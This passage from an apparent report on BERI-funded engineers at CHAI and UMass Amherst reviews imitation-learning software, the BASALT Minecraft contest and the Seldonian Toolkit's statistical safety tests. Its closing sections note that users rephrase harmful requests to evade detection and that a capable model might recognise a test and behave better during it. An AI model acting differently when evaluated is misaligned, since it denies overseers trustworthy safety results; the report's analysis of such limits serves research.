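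They suggest that the cause lies in how the images differ. A picture of a plane differs from a picture of a deer in almost every respect, so a network that captures the most visible differences will separate them. In MAGICAL, however, an agent may need to turn left in one image and right in another that looks nearly identical. In the Procgen game CoinRun, one method's network mostly attended to the background, which changes quickly and makes images easy to tell apart, and neglected the obstacles. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mainly visual inspection of what the networks had learned, and the team offered it as a hypothesis for others to test.

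I think this is the clearest example of what a lab can gain from engineers. The result depended on running many methods through the same code with a strong baseline, and a negative result that takes so much work is not an obvious way to earn a PhD. CHAI released the code so that others could repeat the experiments or assemble new methods. It is unclear how much anyone has used it since.

### A competition without a score

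The third project was BASALT, a 2021 contest in which teams trained agents for tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as building a waterfall. People can recognize a good waterfall but have no formula for one, so the organizers provided no reward function. They hoped to stop researchers from testing methods for learning from people on problems where a programmed score would work just as well.

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the contest's proposal, contrasts it with MineRL Diamond, an existing Minecraft competition. Diamond gave every task a reward function, limited teams to a fixed set of demonstrations, and restricted their methods to keep them from building in knowledge of the game. BASALT allowed any kind of feedback that a contractor who knew Minecraft could give after at most 30 minutes of extra instruction. It measured how well agents did the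 task and how efficiently they used human feedback, whereas Diamond focused on how little practice in the game an agent needed.

Human judges are slow and disagree with each other, while a programmed score is free and gives the same answer every time. But with human judges, a team can't submit thousands of slightly different agents and keep whichever scores best, a common way to get flattering results on a benchmark.

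*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest and lists Wang and Wild second and third among its 16 authors. The first author, Rohin Shah, had been a PhD student at CHAI. These three are the only authors from Berkeley, so the engineers were probably among the main organizers, although it is unclear which parts of the work they did. Running such a contest takes a lot of engineering, because teams need a working environment, example code and a reliable way to submit agents.

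The competition ran again in 2022 with a new emphasis on fine-tuning foundation models, which are large models already trained on broad data. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the organizers collected human judgments of the agents and ranked the entries by TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each competitor's skill from match results. In December 2023, *BEDD* introduced a dataset of demonstrations and evaluations so that researchers could keep using the BASALT tasks outside a contest. *BEDD* argued that most standard benchmarks still let an agent identify the task without human feedback. The original organizers had hoped to hold the competition every year, but it is unclear whether it ran after 2022.

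### Compared with the 2017 plan

Wild's and Wang's known work best covers two of the tasks BERI planned for an engineer in 2017: releasing software and comparing algorithms. The library and the code for the representation-learning study are public, and the whole study compares algorithms. The library also reproduced several published methods, with the exceptions in the benchmark.

The match is weakest for the plan to implement theoretical algorithms. CHAI's own theoretical work centers on assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose preferences it does not know. None of the library's seven algorithms solves assistance games. They are established methods, mostly from other groups, that CHAI's researchers needed as tools and points of comparison. The engineers may have implemented CHAI's theory in code that never became public, but the projects credited to them include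 neither such code nor the AI virtual assistant that BERI expected its hires to help develop.

BERI had not planned for competitions, or for engineers who did their own research. It had expected the engineers' coding to earn them no publications, but Wild and Wang did that coding and also became authors. *Adversarial Policies*, a 2020 paper led by Gleave and co-written by Wild, showed that one trained agent can make another fail by acting in a seemingly random way, even if the other agent had looked robust in other tests. MIT Technology Review covered the paper, and in 2023 Gleave and a partly different team published a similar attack on Go programs that play better than any human. It is unclear how much Wild contributed to the 2020 paper. The 2017 plan had described a technical service, but the placements seem to have given CHAI two junior colleagues.

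## The placement at UMass Amherst: a software library for machine learning with safety tests

The Autonomous Learning Laboratory at UMass Amherst studies reinforcement learning and safe machine learning. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded the lab, and UMass Amherst lists Philip Thomas as its co-director. BERI accepted the lab as a trial collaborator in July 2020. Thomas, Barto and four colleagues had recently published a paper in *Science* on Seldonian algorithms, which they named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. These algorithms let a user define unacceptable behavior and limit the chance that the resulting model behaves that way.

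UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* lists ten more conference papers on the subject by the end of 2021. The lab's website has tutorials on writing a simple Seldonian algorithm, but a hospital or bank that wanted to use one would still have had to write most of the software itself. In November 2021 Bernath, posting as sawyer, advertised for a full-time engineer to write a library that researchers could build on and companies could apply to high-risk problems. BERI expected the engineer to finish "the core functionality" within a year.

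### The grant and the doubts about it

The Long-Term Future Fund gave BERI $250,000 for a developer's salary for 12 months. The fund's report *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, explains the grant. Evan Hubinger, the fund manager who evaluated the application, thought the Seldonian framework "centers real safety concerns in a useful way" compared with many other ways of thinking about machine learning. He was less excited about the existing Seldonian algorithms. He wanted Thomas to keep developing the general framework, and a library seemed a reasonably good way to support that.

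Thomas's group calls the algorithms "surprisingly simple" in UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* and hopes that other researchers will invent better ones. But a library mostly makes existing algorithms easier to use. It advances the framework only if other people build on it, so Hubinger's reason for the grant depended on researchers whom neither BERI nor Thomas controlled.

Hubinger's main caveat was that Thomas had very little experience hiring and managing research engineers, and so might find it quite difficult to turn the grant into productive engineering work. Hubinger and BERI gave Thomas some help with this, though it is unclear what the help consisted of. Hubinger was hopeful that the grant would produce good work.

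Yonatan, a reader of the job advertisement, thought the job might suit them or someone they knew, but could make only "an uninformed guess" at how useful the work would be for AI safety. Yonatan asked whether people in AI safety had discussed this openly. Bernath knew of no such discussion. He pointed to the lab's website and paper, and added that the Long-Term Future Fund was paying for the work, which might be evidence of its value to anyone who trusted the fund's judgment.

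That answer was honest but not very informative. The fund published its reasons in 2022 at the earliest, so a candidate could not have read them when the job was first advertised. They were a short explanation by one manager, who was favorable about the framework but lukewarm about the algorithms the engineer would implement.

### How a Seldonian algorithm works

An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the model that does its main task best, and any harm is a side effect. Thomas's group used three standard methods to predict 43,303 students' university grades from their entrance exam scores. The average prediction errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to the women's disadvantage.

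A Seldonian algorithm needs two more things from the user. One is a function g that measures behavior and is above zero when the behavior is unacceptable. The other is δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting an unacceptable model. For the students, g was the gap between the average errors for men and women, minus 0.05. If D is the data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns, UMass Amherst defines the requirement as:

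Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The user can set several such constraints. With δ at 0.05, Thomas's algorithms kept the gap within the limit in the student example.

Users do not always have to write a formula. In an example about insulin pumps, a medical researcher marks the past blood-sugar records that show dangerously low levels, without needing to know which pump settings cause them. The algorithm then limits the probability of changing the settings in a way that makes such episodes more frequent.

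UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the basic method. The algorithm divides the data into two parts and uses the first to pick a candidate, a model that does the main task well and looks likely to satisfy the constraint. Because the algorithm searched many models for one that looks safe, its estimate of g on those data is probably too optimistic. It therefore tests the candidate on the unused second part. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* puts 40% of the data in the first part and 60% in the second, but describes this split as arbitrary.

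The test has to allow for luck. Suppose there are m test points, the average estimate of g is ḡ, and the estimates have standard deviation s. One common choice of upper confidence bound is:

U = ḡ + t × s / √m

Here t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ and m. The algorithm returns the candidate if U is zero or less, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

For example, a candidate might have an estimated g of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with δ set to 0.05. With 400 test points, t is about 1.65 and s / √m is 0.01, so U is about −0.024 and the candidate passes. With 50 test points, t is about 1.68 and s / √m is about 0.028, so U is about +0.007 and the algorithm finds no solution, because 50 points are too few to rule out an unacceptable model. The candidate would need about 70 test points to pass, or roughly 117 data points in total with a 40/60 split.

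### What the guarantee depends on

The t-bound assumes that the test points are independent draws from the same distribution and that their average follows a normal distribution. The second assumption is usually reasonable for large samples but can fail for small ones, or when a few extreme values dominate the average. Thomas's group calls an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable assumptions that may be false, such as this one.

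A user can avoid the normality assumption with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only independent values within a known range. For a range of width w, the bound is ḡ + w × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m). In the example above, with a width of 1 and 400 test points, the bound is about +0.021, so the candidate that passed the t-test now fails. It would need about 940 test points to pass.

The guarantee also covers the whole procedure, not each model it returns, and "No Solution Found" counts as safe. Suppose the algorithm runs 100 times on a problem with no acceptable solution, and it returns "No Solution Found" 95 times and an unacceptable model five times. That meets the requirement with δ at 0.05, although every model it returned was unacceptable.

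A related danger is that a user who gets no solution will naturally adjust the settings and try again, which gives unacceptable candidates more chances to pass. If ten unacceptable candidates each had a 5% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Users who keep retrying need fresh test data or a stricter δ.

The most serious problem arises when the data after deployment differ from the test data. Suppose that 90% of the test cases are common ones with an average g of −0.06, and 10% are rare ones with an average of +0.14. The overall average is −0.04, as before. If rare cases exceed 30% of the total after deployment, the average rises above zero and the model becomes unacceptable. A larger test set would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise average for the original mixture.

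In 2022, Thomas's group published a Seldonian algorithm for cases where the people a model serves differ demographically from those in the training data. The library did not initially include this algorithm.

### The toolkit

Austin Hoag's link to BERI is much clearer than that of the engineers at CHAI, because he gave BERI as his affiliation in the 2023 paper *Seldonian Toolkit*. Hoag was the first author, and his four co-authors, including Kostas and Thomas, were at UMass. The paper credits three National Science Foundation grants and a gift from BERI. It states that the algorithm itself was not new, and it contributed software that other people could use.

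The core of the toolkit is the Engine, a Python library that trains and tests models. A user provides data, a type of model and one or more constraints. For example, a bank might require that the shares of men and women who get loans differ by no more than 15 percentage points, which the Engine reads as:

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

PR is the positive rate, the share of people for whom the model predicts "yes". The Engine turns this text into a calculation, searches for a candidate model, runs the safety test, and returns either that model or "NSF" ("No Solution Found"). A graphical interface lets people assemble constraints from blocks instead of typing them.

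The other Python library, Experiments, helps users find out how much the constraint reduces accuracy and how much data they need. It runs the Engine many times on increasing amounts of data and draws three plots, which show how well the models perform, how often the Engine finds a solution, and how often that solution breaks the constraint.

In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D*, a model predicts which of 1,000 people in Germany are high credit risks, based on their credit records. The constraint required the lower of the positive rates for men and women to be at least 90% of the higher one, with δ set to 0.05. The algorithm ran 50 times at each of 15 sample sizes, from one record to 1,000. *Tutorial D* compares the results with those from ordinary logistic regression and Fairlearn, a library designed to make models fairer.

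The Seldonian models never broke the constraint, while logistic regression and Fairlearn often did. As the sample grew toward 1,000 records, the Seldonian models' performance approached that of logistic regression, but even then the algorithm sometimes found no solution. Fairlearn could not express the same constraint, so the tutorial repeated the comparison with one that both libraries could handle, with similar results.

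This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the experiment was set up so that they would. It drew its samples at random from the original 1,000 records and judged the models on those same records, treating them as the real world, so it didn't test the models on new kinds of borrowers. A classifier that guessed at random never broke the constraint either, because its guesses were equally bad for men and women. A model can therefore satisfy the user's definition of fairness and still be useless.

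### Releases and users

The lab produced software despite Hubinger's worry about management. The package listing piwheels' *seldonian-experiments* dates the first version of the Experiments library to July 2022, eight months after the job advertisement, and lists 22 versions up to January 2024. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog*, later versions of the toolkit added a facial recognition example, more options for reinforcement learning, and support for decision trees and for neural networks written in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

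The changelog also lists a bug that made the Engine use the wrong sample size for its confidence bounds in some unusual cases. The proof covers the algorithm, not the code, so a programming error like this can invalidate the guarantee without any visible sign. Maintenance therefore matters more for this library than for most research code. It is unclear whether releases continued after early 2024. The version of the Engine described in PyPI's *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, 0.7.3, was still numbered as a pre-release.

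The work continued beyond the original 12 months, and BERI found more money for the collaboration. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $150,000 from Jaan Tallinn for BERI's work with Thomas's lab and $168,000 for its work with CHAI. If all $150,000 went to engineering, the two UMass grants would have paid for about two years of engineering at the higher yearly cost estimated earlier, which fits the dates of the releases. Hoag may have been one of the two machine-learning engineers listed in BERI's 2023 tax filing.

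There is much less evidence that people used the toolkit. In 2023 six groups of computer science graduate students at UMass were applying it to different problems and giving feedback. They were a convenient test group, but according to the job advertisement the toolkit was meant for companies. Researchers have kept extending the framework, for example to teams of agents in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), but it is unclear whether they used Hoag's code.

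### Relevance to advanced AI

The work is arguably relevant because developers of powerful systems also need to set limits on a model's behavior before deploying it, and to refuse to deploy a model that has not met them. Scott Niekum, another UMass professor, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Scott Niekum* that many safety problems are best addressed while AI systems are being designed, because it may be too late to change the basic technology once the harm appears.

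Hoag, who had by then moved to Sony AI, worked with Niekum, Thomas and other researchers to apply the approach to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), they trained a "cost model" on people's judgments of which of two responses was more harmful. They defined g as a language model's average cost minus a permitted level. During training they added a margin to the estimated cost so that the finished model would be more likely to pass the safety test, which they then ran on separate prompts.

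They tested the method on three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On 100 prompts, they compared one of these models with a model trained with an earlier method, Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged the first model's responses less harmful 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. In 30 trials with the smallest model and δ at 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

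The guarantee probably suits narrower systems better. A bank can count how many men and women get loans, but the language-model guarantee is about the average score from a cost model, a trained network whose estimates of harm can be wrong. An average can also hide rare disasters. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues reserved 4,000 prompts for the safety test. A dangerous response that occurs once in 100,000 prompts would have about a 96% chance of not appearing in a test of that size.

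The problem of changing data is also worse for language models. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the prompts a model receives in use come from the same distribution as those in training, but acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. A sufficiently capable model might also recognize a test and behave better during it. Independent test points would not help with either problem.

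*Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which presents a rival method for controlling risk, points out another limit: a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else trained. A company could still run a safety test on a model it had bought, but if the model failed, the test would not make it safer.

The toolkit looks more useful for loans and insulin pumps than for the systems that worry BERI's donors. Hubinger made a better argument for the grant, which was that it would help Thomas develop the framework. The language-model paper is the best evidence for this so far, but its code is separate from the toolkit, and the team might have written the paper without the placement.
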